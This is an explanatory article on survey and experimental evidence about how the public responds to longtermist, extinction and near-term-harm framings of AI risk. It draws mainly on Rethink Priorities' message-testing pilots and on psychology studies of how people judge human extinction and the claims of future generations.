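# How longtermist, extinction and near-term framings of AI risk perform in surveys and experiments

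## Three reasons for acting on AI risk, and how their appeal is tested

Some people worry about the present or near-term harms of artificial intelligence (AI), such as lost jobs, biased decisions, misinformation and injury to children. Others fear that future systems, more capable than humans and outside their control, could cause human extinction. Many in this second group came to the subject through effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways of helping others that do the most good, and longtermism, a view in moral philosophy that gives great weight to the interests of future generations. Both groups can want the same laws, but they have to decide which reason to give when they ask the public for support. Since 2022, researchers and campaign organisations have run surveys and experiments to find out how people respond to each reason.

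Suppose a campaign wants a law under which AI companies must pass an independent safety test before they release their most powerful systems. A longtermist framing justifies the law by its effects on future generations or the far future:

> Billions of people could live after us, and mistakes with AI now could spoil their world for thousands of years. We should test AI first for their sake.

An extinction framing rests on the danger that AI could kill everyone, and needs no view about the value of people yet to be born:

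> AI that slips out of human control could kill everyone on Earth, including you and your family. Test it first.

A near-term-harm framing points to damage that is happening now or soon will:

> AI chatbots that nobody checked are already hurting children. Test them first.

The policy is the same each time. Almost everything else changes.

| Framing | Who suffers | When | How likely it sounds | How concrete it is |
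|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longtermist | People not yet born | Centuries from now | Hard for anyone to judge | Abstract |
| Extinction | Everyone, the reader included | Within a lifetime | Far-fetched to some, alarming to others | Clear outcome, unclear cause |
| Near-term harm | Children of a familiar kind | Now | It has already happened | Familiar victims and products |

Psychologists describe most of these differences as psychological distance. *Climate Change From a Distance*, a paper on how remote global warming feels to people, lists four kinds: when an event occurs, where, to whom, and whether it occurs at all. The near-term message is close on all four. The longtermist message is distant in time, concerns strangers and is uncertain. The extinction message is close in one respect, because its victims would include the reader, but many readers consider extinction unlikely. Greater distance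 also goes with more abstract thinking, so the columns of the table are not independent.

Because the messages differ in several ways at once, a campaign that finds the message about children beats the one about future generations cannot tell whether the victims, the date or the concreteness made the difference. Careful wording only partly helps, because readers fill in what the writer leaves out. In *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) pointed out that people who learn one attribute of a scenario also revise their beliefs about others. For example, when researchers label an imaginary country "a democracy", respondents change their beliefs about where it is. Similarly, someone who reads that AI could kill everyone may infer that it will happen soon, or that the speaker isn't credible.

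In *Testing Framings of EA and Longtermism* (2024), Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with close ties to effective altruism, showed each American respondent one of two descriptions of work on AI risk. The milder one mentioned making advanced AI safe "through research and regulation", while the other mentioned threats that could cause human extinction. The second description adds extinction but also drops the remedy, so a difference in ratings could come from either change.

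The term "existential risk" means a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential, so the definition itself involves the far future. But many surveys, and many of the people quoted below, use the term to mean only extinction.

### How the dispute became an empirical one

The argument began within effective altruism, over how to introduce newcomers to its ideas. In February 2022 the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda complained that introductory material relied unnecessarily on contested moral philosophy. He wrote in *Post 45* that two claims were enough: that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime, and that engineered or natural pandemics have at least a 0.1% chance. He thought these claims were already strange enough, and that each additional premise made it easier to lose the listener.

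Two months later, the blogger Scott Alexander made much the same case to a wider readership in *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022). He started from the researcher Ajeya Cotra's forecast of a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. If that is roughly right, he argued, then for anyone under about 50 the victims of an AI catastrophe are "you and everyone you know", and it is perverse to open with the moral standing of people in the year 30,000. He saw three advantages in dropping the longtermist premise. Listeners immediately grasp a compelling problem. Critics can no longer say that the speaker neglects people who are suffering today. The remaining disagreement is about whether the danger is really so high, which he thought was the right thing to debate.

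Alexander did not think the two views were equivalent. He imagined a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and averting a 1% chance of a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people alive. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives, so someone who counts only the living should be indifferent. But a longtermist would prevent the war, because extinction would also prevent future people from being born. He doubted that such choices arise often in practice. He also limited his advice to conversations with non-philosophers, and said that philosophers whose real motive is longtermist should say so.

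The most important reply came from William MacAskill, the philosopher whose book *What We Owe the Future* was about to make the longtermist case to the public. He said he was promoting only longtermism, which he now defined as the view that the interests of future generations are *a* key moral priority of our time, and not strong longtermism, which makes them *the* key priority. He also reported that Rethink Priorities had tested messages on the educated general public, and that longtermism and existential risk had done about equally well. The three best messages were an argument from the Covid-19 pandemic for preparing against threats to humanity's long-term future, a warning that one's children or grandchildren would probably face some disaster, and an appeal for a good future for our children's grandchildren. As names for the danger, "global catastrophic risk" (a risk of worldwide disaster,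 whether or not humanity survives it) and "long-term risk" both did much better than "existential risk".

This support is weaker than it first appears. None of the three winning messages MacAskill listed tells readers that they themselves may die, which is the pitch Alexander recommended, and MacAskill gave no sign that anyone had tried it. The tests also didn't include a message about AI. The closest was a question about how much government should prepare for each of about ten risks. AI came last, though MacAskill did not think that result showed very much. A commenter who replied to him could find no report of the tests, and read the three messages as evidence for risk messaging because two of them focus far more on risk than on the distant future.

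Other objections under the post were not about data. The extinction pitch depends on a high probability, and a listener who puts the danger at one in a thousand may see no reason to act, whereas a longtermist still has one because so much is at stake. One participant who taught introductory courses replied that a 10% chance of extinction over a century is about 0.1% a year, or seven million expected deaths a year among some seven billion people. Even a 1% chance gives 700,000, which he put on a par with malaria. Another participant, who often talked to newcomers, found that they accepted longtermism more readily than the idea that AI might personally kill them. A psychology professor suspected that plenty of people would respond better to a hopeful vision of the future than to alarm, and added that how many was an empirical question.

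Nanda and MacAskill were addressing more than one question because they had different audiences in mind. Nanda was picturing an engaged partner in a conversation of ten minutes or more. MacAskill was thinking of podcast audiences and newspaper readers, and he expected the best framing to vary by audience.

Rethink Priorities later sought funding on the grant-making site Manifund to test the framings publicly. Its proposal, *Testing responses to "effective altruism", "longtermism", "existential risk" etc*, described the debate so far as resting largely on "a priori speculation". The organisation had tested messages before, but more than 80% of its projects were private commissions whose results it usually could not publish, including the tests MacAskill had cited. David Moss, who managed the team, wrote in the comments that nobody pays for such broad studies because they are somewhat useful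 to many organisations but not decisive for any. The team promised to compare reactions to longtermism, existential risk and specific dangers, and to measure interest and dislike as well as popularity. It warned that all the framings might perform alike, which it thought would still be worth knowing, and that decision-makers might ignore useful results or read too much into them. The funder Open Philanthropy covered the rest of the budget. In the first published results, longtermism was less popular than the other terms and concepts in the comparison.

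### Random assignment and the two designs

Without an experiment, the evidence tends to look like *Summarizing the comments on William MacAskill's NYT opinion*, a 2022 post that tallies the reactions in about 300 reader comments on a newspaper essay about longtermism. The writer acknowledged that the commenters were probably older and more liberal than the country as a whole, and that people who mildly approve of an article seldom write in. Even a perfect count would not have shown how the same readers would have reacted to an essay about extinction, which is what a campaigner needs to know.

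A survey experiment supplies that comparison. The researcher randomly assigns respondents to different versions of a questionnaire, so the groups start out alike on average in age, politics and everything else. As EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains, differences in their answers then reflect the difference in versions plus random noise.

In a between-subjects design, each person sees only one version. For example, a study of the three messages about safety tests might divide 3,000 adults into four equal groups. One group reads the longtermist message, one the extinction message and one the near-term message, while the control group reads nothing or something unrelated. Everyone then answers the same question about the law. The effect of the extinction message is that group's average answer minus the control group's, and comparing the averages of two message groups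 shows which message did better. A study without a control group can still rank the messages, but it cannot show whether the top-ranked message raised support or only lowered it least. Control groups matter a good deal for testing the distraction hypothesis, the claim that attention to extinction from AI reduces concern about its immediate harms, because the test depends on how concerned people would have been without that attention.

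In a within-subjects design, each person rates several versions of a message, and the researcher compares that person's ratings with one another. This makes the comparison more precise because it removes the variation that comes from some people rating everything high and others rating everything low. If people's ratings of two messages correlate at 0.5 and are equally spread out, a within-subjects study needs only a quarter as many people as a between-subjects study to measure the difference equally well. For this reason, *The Experimentalist Looks Within*, a working paper in economics, disputes the habit of always choosing the between-subjects design.

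When respondents rate several messages, however, the order can affect the ratings, and people judge each message against the others. Outside a survey, they would usually see only one. Rethink Priorities acknowledged this problem in its own studies when a reader asked how to interpret the scores. It said that having every respondent rate several items was an inexpensive way to gain statistical power but made the ratings implicitly comparative. To estimate how many more people one name would attract than another, it said, it would have to show each person only one name.

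### What the studies measure

A framing can succeed at several different things. In order of distance from action, the main outcomes are these:

1. Liking a message. Respondents rate it, or pick it over another.
2. Concern. They report how much AI worries them, or how likely they think a disaster is.
3. Support for regulation, such as the law on safety tests.
4. Stated willingness to act. They say they would sign a petition, give money or write to a politician.
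5. Observed action. The researcher records whether they actually do it.
6. Joining the field. Someone changes a course of study or a career in order to work on AI risk.

A framing that succeeds on one measure may not succeed on the next. Results can differ even between similar measures of appeal. British respondents in the Rethink Priorities studies liked pandemic preparedness about as much as AI safety but were much less keen to learn more about it. Salience, meaning how important people think an issue is compared with others, comes between concern and policy. A voter can believe that AI might end the human race and favour a law against it, but still vote based on food prices.

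Shifting attitudes has changed behaviour less than climate researchers hoped. Writers on climate change have often urged campaigners to make warming feel closer, in time and place, so that people will act. *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior*, a 2025 paper on hikers affected by wildfires, finds little evidence in earlier research that this works on its own, and notes that many of the supporting findings are only correlations. The extinction framing of AI risk may likewise fail to produce action if all it does is make the danger feel closer.

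Another difficulty is that surveys guarantee attention to a message, which ordinary life does not. *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?* (Barabas and Jerit, 2010) compared three national survey experiments on immigration and Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, with two real government announcements on the same topics. Information changed knowledge and attitudes in the surveys, but the announcements had no discernible effect on the public at large.

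Concern can even lead people to act in ways campaigners don't want. MacAskill worried that listeners might understand how powerful AI could be, decide the danger is small compared with the benefits to themselves, and try to speed up its development.

The messages that work best for recruitment may differ from those that work best with the general public. In *EA and longtermism not a crux for saving the world*, Zabel (2023) urged those who recruit people to reduce existential risk to talk more about that risk and transformative technology, and less about effective altruism and longtermism. *Longtermist causes is a tricky classification*, another 2023 post, makes an observation consistent with her advice, that many people now working on AI risk and pandemics are not significantly motivated by the long-term future. This shows that people can enter the field without longtermism as a significant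 motive, but not which message drew them in. Average public ratings are a poor guide to that, because a field recruits from the few who respond strongly. A message that persuades one person in a hundred to change career and leaves the rest unmoved would serve a recruiter very well but would not help a campaign that needs majority support for a law.

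## Ratings of names and descriptions: the Rethink Priorities studies

In November 2024 Rethink Priorities published three pilot studies, two with American adults and one with British adults, that measured how much people like different framings. Respondents rated names or short descriptions of causes and ideas on a seven-point scale from "Dislike a great deal" to "Like a great deal". The team weighted the answers so that each sample resembled its country's adult population in age, education, region, politics and several other respects.

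Longtermism did badly in both studies that included it. This result is easy to overinterpret, because the items rated above it were mostly causes and fields of work rather than other reasons for acting on AI.

### Safe AI and the threat of extinction

One of the American studies left out longtermism and tested how people react to different descriptions of the same cause. About 1,400 adults read descriptions of eight causes, including AI risk, climate change, pandemics and the welfare of farmed animals, without seeing the causes' names. For each one, they rated how much they liked or disliked "a movement that promotes giving resources to this area". The team wrote a moderate and a more controversial description of each cause and showed each respondent one of the two at random. About 700 people therefore read each description, and most people read a mixture of moderate and controversial ones.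 The comparison between the two versions of a cause is between-subjects, although each respondent also rated the seven other causes at the same time.

The moderate description of AI risk was "Ensuring that advanced artificial intelligence is safe, through research and regulation." The controversial one was about preventing "possible threats from advanced artificial intelligence" that might lead to human extinction. It adds extinction, leaves out research and regulation, and changes the goal. Preventing "possible threats" sounds defensive and speculative, whereas making a technology safe sounds constructive and fairly certain to be useful. A cleaner test would compare the moderate sentence with the same sentence plus a few words, such as "because it could otherwise cause human extinction".

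Controversial descriptions generally did worse, but by varying amounts. The loss was large for factory farming and the welfare of digital minds, while the two versions did equally well for climate change and pandemics. Rethink Priorities puts AI in neither group in its discussion. That would fit a moderate loss from the extinction wording, but a figure would be needed to confirm it.

Mentioning the end of humanity does not always put people off. The controversial pandemic description warned of disastrous pandemics, including man-made ones, "which could threaten the destruction of humanity", and people liked it as much as the description about strengthening health systems. Rethink Priorities suspected that Covid-19 had made such warnings sound less alarmist about pandemics than about other threats. It also acknowledged that the two pandemic descriptions might not have differed enough. With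 only two descriptions per cause, the team could not tell whether people were reacting to the word "extinction", to the word "campaigning" (which appeared in the controversial description of factory farming) or to how radical the description sounded overall.

Every cause appealed most to Democrats and least to Republicans. The gap was widest on climate change, and the team had seen the same pattern in earlier surveys.

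### Is the trouble with the name or the idea?

In the other American study, Rethink Priorities randomly split about 2,100 adults into three groups: 690 rated names alone, 696 rated descriptions alone, and 710 saw names and descriptions together. A campaign can change a name that people dislike if they like its description, but a new name will not be enough if they are cool towards the description as well.

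Five of the nine items were effective altruism, effective giving, high impact giving, global priorities research and longtermism. Three were names for work on large-scale dangers: existential risk reduction, global catastrophic risk reduction and existential security. The last was "positive action", a vaguely pleasant movement that the team made up as a benchmark because few people would object to it. The team told participants who rated only the names that they did not need to have heard of them and should not look them up.

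Existential risk reduction and global catastrophic risk reduction had the same description, a field that seeks to reduce risks from pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and "dangerous technological developments that place civilization at risk". In the group that saw names and descriptions together, each person saw this text with one of the two names, chosen at random. Only the name varied, so a difference in ratings would have to come from the name. This makes the comparison much cleaner than the one between the two AI texts.

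The sample is also small, since no more than about 355 people can have read the description under each name. If ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is plausible on a seven-point scale, the margin of error on the difference would be over 0.2 points, and a slight advantage for either name would be indistinguishable from noise. Rethink Priorities reported that global catastrophic risk reduction was fairly popular in all three conditions. When shown as a name alone, it came just behind effective giving and high impact giving, but the team did not claim that it was more popular than existential risk reduction.

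People rated most names considerably lower without a description, mainly because more of them gave a neutral answer. Fairly self-explanatory names, such as "effective giving", scored about as well alone. "Existential security", whose meaning is less obvious, scored poorly alone but better with a description.

Respondents rated longtermism poorly whether they saw its name, a description without the name, or both. Rethink Priorities also asked people to pick their favourite and least favourite items, and they chose longtermism least often as their favourite and most often as their least favourite. The name may well put people off, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because people who never saw it were also unenthusiastic.

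Those people read a definition of the moral view that improving the far future, perhaps centuries or millennia from now, is "a key moral priority of our time". It did not mention AI or any other danger, and gave no example of what anyone might do. The description of catastrophic risk, by contrast, listed threats that most people already recognise. A reader of the results found the gap puzzling, since many of these catastrophes would also matter mostly through their long-term effects. Rethink Priorities replied that people may care about avoiding catastrophes for the sake of the near future, that "longtermism" may be unclear or sound like an ideology, and that the description was abstract and explicit about how distant the benefits might be. The study cannot separate these explanations, and the remoteness of future generations is only one of them.

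### AI safety against longtermism in Britain

In the third study, about 1,200 British adults rated seven items, including both AI safety and longtermism, each with a name and a description. The wording appears in *Would UK respondents like "effective altruism" or "Global catastrophic risk reduction" more?*, a question the team posted on the prediction site Manifold. The table shortens the descriptions and gives the averages that Rethink Priorities stated as numbers.

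| Item | What respondents read, in brief | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Making advanced AI safe through research and regulation | 6.00 |
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | Reducing risks from pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and dangerous technology | 5.95 |
| Pandemic preparedness | Stronger health systems to detect and respond to outbreaks | Similar to the two above |
| Effective altruism | Finding the best ways to help others and acting on them | Similar to effective giving |
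| Climate change action | Dealing with the effects of warming and using less fossil fuel | Similar to effective giving |
| Effective giving | Using evidence to decide where to donate | 5.65 |
| Longtermism | Treating influence on the far future as a key moral priority | 4.75 |

On average, the British public liked longtermism a little, but less than everything else on the list. It averaged 4.75 on a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as the neutral midpoint. This numbering follows from AI safety's average of 6.00, which would be impossible on a scale from −3 to 3 and on a scale from 0 to 6 would mean that every respondent gave the top rating. In a later comment, Moss called longtermism "distinctively unpopular as a framing", which is fair as a comparison with the other items but misleading if taken to mean that most people were hostile.

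The ratings may not show even mild liking, because every item on the list sounds worthy and survey respondents tend to rate worthy-sounding things favorably. One reader suggested adding something that everyone would consider mediocre, such as "effective lawnmowing", to show what a low score looks like. Rethink Priorities agreed that this comparison would help. If that item also scored 4.7, longtermism's rating would look much worse.

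The same reader asked how big a gap between averages has to be before it matters. A gap of 0.8 is huge if nearly everyone answers 5 or 6, but modest if the answers are spread across the whole scale. Rethink Priorities suggested the **probability of superiority**, which takes the spread into account. It is the chance that a randomly chosen rating of one item is higher than a randomly chosen rating of another, with ties split evenly.

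Imagine that three people rate AI safety 7, 6 and 5, and that the ratings of longtermism are 6, 5 and 3. There are nine ways to pair a rating of one with a rating of the other:

| | Longtermism 6 | Longtermism 5 | Longtermism 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI safety 7** | AI safety higher | AI safety higher | AI safety higher |
| **AI safety 6** | Tie | AI safety higher | AI safety higher |
| **AI safety 5** | Longtermism higher | Tie | AI safety higher |

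AI safety is higher in six of the nine pairs and ties in two. Counting each tie as half gives seven out of nine, or 78%. A result of 50% would mean that neither item tends to be rated higher.

The real figure for AI safety over longtermism was also about 78%. It was 61% for AI safety over effective giving and only about 51% for AI safety over global catastrophic risk reduction. Longtermism trailed the other items by much more than they differed from one another. Rethink Priorities estimated that even effective giving, the next lowest item, would beat longtermism by about 70% to 30% if people had to choose between the two.

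Rethink Priorities explained the 78% as the share of people who could be expected to rate AI safety higher than longtermism. The actual share could be smaller, because the statistic includes half of the people who rate the two the same, and many people will give two items the same rating on a seven-point scale. The statistic would be 78% if 78% of people rated AI safety higher and 22% rated longtermism higher. It would also be 78% if 56% rated AI safety higher, 44% rated the two the same and nobody rated longtermism higher. The public would be much more divided in the first case than in the second.

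Respondents compared an abstract moral view that did not mention AI with the moderate AI safety text from the American study, which called for research and regulation and did not hint at extinction. **The 78% therefore does not show that the extinction framing beats the longtermist one**, because neither "AI could kill you" nor "make AI safe for the sake of future generations" was an option. It does give campaigners a reason not to introduce AI safety to the general public through longtermism as a doctrine, since the cause is popular without it. Rethink Priorities drew roughly this conclusion, and added that promoting global catastrophic risk reduction as a general category might work just as well, so an idea's breadth does not seem to be what reduces its support.

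### Interest, age and failed predictions

The British respondents also had to pick the one topic they were most interested in learning more about, according to *Would a larger share of the UK public be interested in learning*, another of the Manifold questions. Global catastrophic risk reduction came first, AI safety did about as well, and longtermism came last again. Pandemic preparedness lagged despite its high ratings, perhaps because people felt they had heard enough about it after Covid-19.

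Everyone could pick only one topic, so a topic that was everybody's second choice would have scored zero. The measure is still closer than a rating to what a recruiter wants to know, because someone can approve of a cause without ever reading about it.

In both countries, younger people rated longtermism higher than older people did, though it still did poorly among the young. The American pattern depends partly on the youngest and oldest age brackets, which had relatively few respondents. In Britain, younger people were also keener on effective altruism, effective giving and climate action, so the age pattern there was not specific to longtermism. A student group might find less resistance to longtermism than the national averages imply, but on this evidence it would still find more interest in AI safety than in longtermism.

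Before publishing, the team opened six markets on Manifold, where people bet play money on the answers to questions, to see whether outsiders could predict the results. The bettors correctly expected Americans to prefer the name "existential risk reduction" to "longtermism", and "global catastrophic risk reduction" to "existential security", but they got the other four wrong. They put a 72% chance on UK respondents liking "effective giving" more than "AI safety", but respondents preferred "AI safety". They also expected "effective giving" to beat "pandemic preparedness", "effective altruism" to beat "global catastrophic risk reduction", and more people to want to learn about pandemics than about AI.

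The odds on the favourites ranged from 62% to 72%. If those odds had been accurate, about four of the six favourites should have won. However, Rethink Priorities chose the questions after seeing the data and used only statistically significant differences, so the score is not a fair test of how well people forecast such things in general. In three of the four mistakes, bettors overestimated how much the public likes a movement for doing good compared with work on a specific danger.

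### Testing a label and testing an argument

Rethink Priorities warned readers against changing their minds too much because of these pilots. The samples were large enough to detect only fairly big differences, especially between demographic groups. The results probably depended on the wording, and a better description of longtermism might have scored higher. In the British study everyone rated the whole list, so longtermism's score of 4.75 partly reflects the other items on it. People may also respond differently when invited to join something than when asked to rate it in the abstract.

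The most important caution for AI messaging is that the team tested labels rather than arguments. A label names an idea, perhaps with a line to explain it, while an argument gives people a reason to accept the idea or act on it. People can dislike the label and still find the argument persuasive. Someone who is indifferent to the word "conservationism" may well sign a petition to save the local woods for their grandchildren. Rethink Priorities said that its results do not show that every longtermist argument would do worse than an argument about catastrophic risk, and that its earlier work had found large differences between individual messages. In the unpublished tests from 2022 that MacAskill described in the comments on *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, longtermism and existential risk did about equally well.

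In a discussion under the 2024 results, one commenter guessed that people would dislike any ethical outlook defined by a time frame, including "shorttermism", and that criticism of short-term thinking would be more popular than longtermism itself. The team thought this could well be true of arguments, but doubted that anyone could successfully brand a whole movement as being against short-termism.

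*Longtermism summary*, an undated account by DM, describes an older pilot that came closer to testing arguments. Rethink Priorities used a seven-point scale to ask people how much they agreed or disagreed with two paragraphs. The presentist argument was that we have a special obligation to people alive and in need today, and that it would be heartless to neglect them to help people who do not exist yet. The longtermist argument was that humanity could survive for thousands or millions of years, so most people may live in the distant future, and that their world could be much better or much worse than ours. Its conclusion was that influencing that future is "much more important than anything else".

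On average, respondents agreed with the presentist paragraph, while their answers to the longtermist one centred on the midpoint. DM suspected that people did not know what to make of the longtermist paragraph, because they would have rejected it if they had simply taken the presentist side. The midpoint is arguably a respectable result for a conclusion as extreme as the claim that the far future matters more than anything else. Few campaigners would ask a voter to agree with that claim, and the pilot did not include a milder argument, such as that future generations deserve some weight when governments regulate AI.

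The pilot also distinguished two attitudes that might make someone unreceptive to longtermism: the belief that people alive now matter more than people who may live later, and doubt that anyone can influence the distant future. The team measured the second with statements such as "There is nothing much we can do to influence the distant future". Both attitudes helped predict which policies people preferred when they had to weigh, for instance, spending on schools and hospitals against spending to counter threats that may destroy humanity.

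A message about AI could affect the two attitudes differently. It probably won't change the mind of someone who thinks that the living come first. But someone who cares about later generations and doubts that we can help them might respond to a concrete example of how a decision made now, such as whether to test AI systems before release, affects those generations. The one-sentence definition of longtermism in the 2024 studies included no such example. Both predictions are guesses, and none of these studies tested them.

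The pilot was small, and DM called many of the demographic estimates imprecise. The education question listed British qualifications, so the respondents were presumably British. The youngest respondents supported the longtermist paragraph most, as in the later studies, and men rated it higher than women did.

### Follow-up since 2024

Alongside the 2024 results, Rethink Priorities said it would analyse respondents' written comments on the names and descriptions and test many more framings, partly to find out whether the word "extinction" itself puts people off. It also planned more realistic experiments in which each person sees only one version of an advertisement for effective altruism and then says, for example, whether they would join a mailing list. This would prevent people from rating items against each other, and it would measure something closer to action than liking is.

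The main published follow-up, *Framing EA* (Moss 2025), addresses different questions. It reports two experiments on phrases that the Centre for Effective Altruism, an organisation that supports the movement, was considering for its website. In the first, 1,453 American adults rated taglines, sentences and nouns, and taglines containing "doing good better" or "do good better" did consistently worse than the others. Because the team noticed this pattern only after seeing the data, and the taglines also differed in other ways, it ran a second experiment with 1,006 people and two matched pairs of taglines. One pair compared "An evidence based way to do the most good" with "An evidence based way to do good better", and the other made the same comparison with taglines beginning "A framework for". In both pairs, the "most good" version scored considerably higher on support and on interest in learning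 more.

Neither experiment included AI or longtermism, so they don't directly show which reason for AI safety the public prefers. But the two taglines in each pair differ in only one phrase, so that phrase must account for the gap in their ratings. The earlier AI comparison lacked this control. An equivalent AI experiment would compare two versions of a sentence about safety tests, one ending with future generations and the other with the death of everyone alive.

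In March 2025, the team wrote in its updates to *Testing responses to "effective altruism", "longtermism", "existential risk" etc* that the qualitative analysis was still a draft. Moss's list of forum posts, whose newest entry dates from January 2026, includes the tagline experiments but no report of the qualitative answers or of an advertisement-style test. The list also includes *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)* (Jamie E and Moss, 2025), a survey of about 5,600 American adults that tracks opinion but does not compare framings.

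The team has said its next studies will probably compare AI framings with general effective altruism framings. In an undated comment, Moss said a study of this kind was already under way and would look at who each framing recruits. The 2024 pilots did not measure recruitment, and the closest they came was asking which topic people would like to hear more about.

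## Experiments on how people judge extinction and future generations

Rethink Priorities found that people were unenthusiastic about longtermism even when the description they read left out the word. Psychologists have studied the underlying idea in more detail, asking how much worse people think extinction would be than a disaster with survivors, how far into the future people's concern reaches, and whether philosophical arguments can extend it. AI appears in these studies at most as one item in a list, so they bear on AI campaigns only indirectly.

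### Losing everyone and losing almost everyone

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a bigger difference between peace and the 99% war than between the two wars, but he thought the opposite. Many researchers who work on extinction agree with him, because humanity could recover from the first war but not the second.

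*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested a version of this on the public. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. The researchers chose 80% to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked no catastrophe best and 100% dying worst then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and 100% dying. The researchers counted those who chose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad". Anyone who considers only the number of deaths should choose the first, which involves four times as many.

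Each person was randomly assigned to see either this basic version or one of four variations. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe left people sterile instead of killing them. A third added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, including that humanity could recover if some people survived but would have no future if everyone died. In the fourth, humanity would eventually enjoy a very long future without war, crime or depression unless it died out.

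The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad among 1,251 British adults, 855 American adults, 196 Oxford students and 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause.

| Version | UK public | US public | Oxford students | Committed to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
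| Sterility | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

These percentages leave out people who gave a different ranking, about a sixth of the British group that saw the basic version. The pattern remains when everyone is included, with British figures of 19% for the basic version, 39% for the reminder and 67% for the very good future. The sterility result is less certain because it could have been due to chance in the American sample.

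Schubert and colleagues concluded that people concentrate on the immediate deaths and neglect the long term unless something draws their attention to it. Campaigners are unusual. Of the 28 who saw the basic version and gave the expected ranking, 24 found extinction uniquely bad without prompting. The sample is tiny, and the result doesn't establish whether this view drew them to the cause or they acquired it afterwards, but it suggests that campaigners should be wary of judging a message by their own reaction to it.

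The effect of the reminder does not show that mentioning future generations would increase support for a law on AI safety. Such a law needs people to care about the whole difference between no catastrophe and extinction. The question asked them to compare two parts of that difference, from no catastrophe to the 80% catastrophe and from there to extinction. The reminder could change how the parts compared without changing the total. It told people that humanity might recover from the 80% catastrophe, so it may have made that outcome seem less bad rather than making extinction seem worse. There was also little room to make extinction seem worse. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, 78% called extinction bad, and the average rating of how strongly they felt that humanity needs to prevent it was 6.0 out of 7.

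### Bad, but not the top priority

People can think extinction is terrible and still want the government to put healthcare first. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 185 Americans whether reducing extinction risk should be "the very highest priority" of governments and society, and 63% said it should. When another 251 Americans ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median respondent in the first survey put the chance of extinction within 100 years at 5%, but said it would have to be 30% for reducing it to be the highest priority.

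Participants also rated possible reasons extinction would be bad. The reasons they rated strongest included the loss of all human progress, our failure in our duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. Many people therefore already accept a longtermist reason when they see it in a list.

Two experiments tested whether changing how people think about the stakes would make extinction a higher priority. In the first, with 1,000 Americans, half were first asked how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million people would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. Their median threshold for human extinction was then 9.5%, compared with 20% in the control group. But when they weighed extinction against healthcare, education and other current issues on a scale from −3 to +3, they averaged 0.64 and the control group 0.54, a difference small enough that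 it could easily be due to chance. In the second experiment, researchers taught people to multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do. The training changed neither their thresholds nor their priorities, and it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%.

Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed. But the two control groups averaged +0.54 in January 2023 and −0.68 in March on what appears to be the same scale. Differences in the samples or in earlier questions could explain some of that gap, but it is larger than we would expect if priorities were fixed. The experiments do give some reason to doubt that larger stakes are what persuades people, and mentioning future generations in a longtermist argument is largely a way of enlarging the stakes.

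### How much future people count

Psychologists including Stylianos Syropoulos, Kyle Fiore Law and Liane Young have spent several years measuring concern for people in the far future. In their main questionnaire, respondents rate seven statements from 0 to 100 for each of four dates between 1,000 and 1,000,000 years ahead. One statement is "Positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time", which is very close to the definition of longtermism that Rethink Priorities used.

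In one experiment in Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024), *Longtermist Education Interventions Increase Concern for and Action to Protect Future Generations*, Americans who had watched an unrelated lecture averaged 66 on this questionnaire. The British rating of longtermism, 4.75 on a scale from 1 to 7, converts to about 63 on the same range. The countries, samples and questions differ, so the close match is partly luck. But both results look like mild approval, which gives little support to the theory that the public loves the idea and is put off only by its name.

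The researchers also single out a committed minority that the average doesn't show. These people score above 75 for the nearest date and don't fall below 75 for the later ones. They made up 23% of a weighted national sample of 1,000 Americans.

Most other people care about descendants, but mainly fairly close ones. In Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025), *Mapping prescriptive beliefs on seventh generation stewardship and increasing the temporal scope of intergenerational concern*, Americans outside the committed minority said that collective decisions should consider about nine future generations on average. The question may have encouraged high answers, since it opened by calling the protection of future generations "a universal value that most people share". The answers also varied so widely that a few very large numbers probably raised the average. In another study in the paper, respondents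 outside the committed minority rated each generation separately and gave very little moral concern to anyone beyond the seventh.

Law and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that for about 80% of people, policies that protect the future may be most appealing when the message stresses benefits in the near future. This is consistent with the messages MacAskill reported as successful, two of which mentioned grandchildren. It also means that "future generations" covers at least two appeals, one about your grandchildren and one about people a million years from now, which may have little in common for most readers.

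The number of future people, which matters so much to longtermists, seems to matter less to the public. In *The Probabilistic Price of Life Across Time*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose repeatedly between saving lives now and saving lives later, with varying chances of success. They used the point at which each person switched options to work out which chances that person valued equally. On average, people valued a 50% chance of saving one life in 1,000 years as much as a 28.5% chance of saving one life today. In a second sample, the future option saved ten lives instead of one, and the equivalent chance today rose only to 37.1%. Multiplying the benefit by ten therefore increased its value by about 30%. The averages include only people with a clear switching point, and the comparison is between two samples, but the increase is still far less than tenfold.

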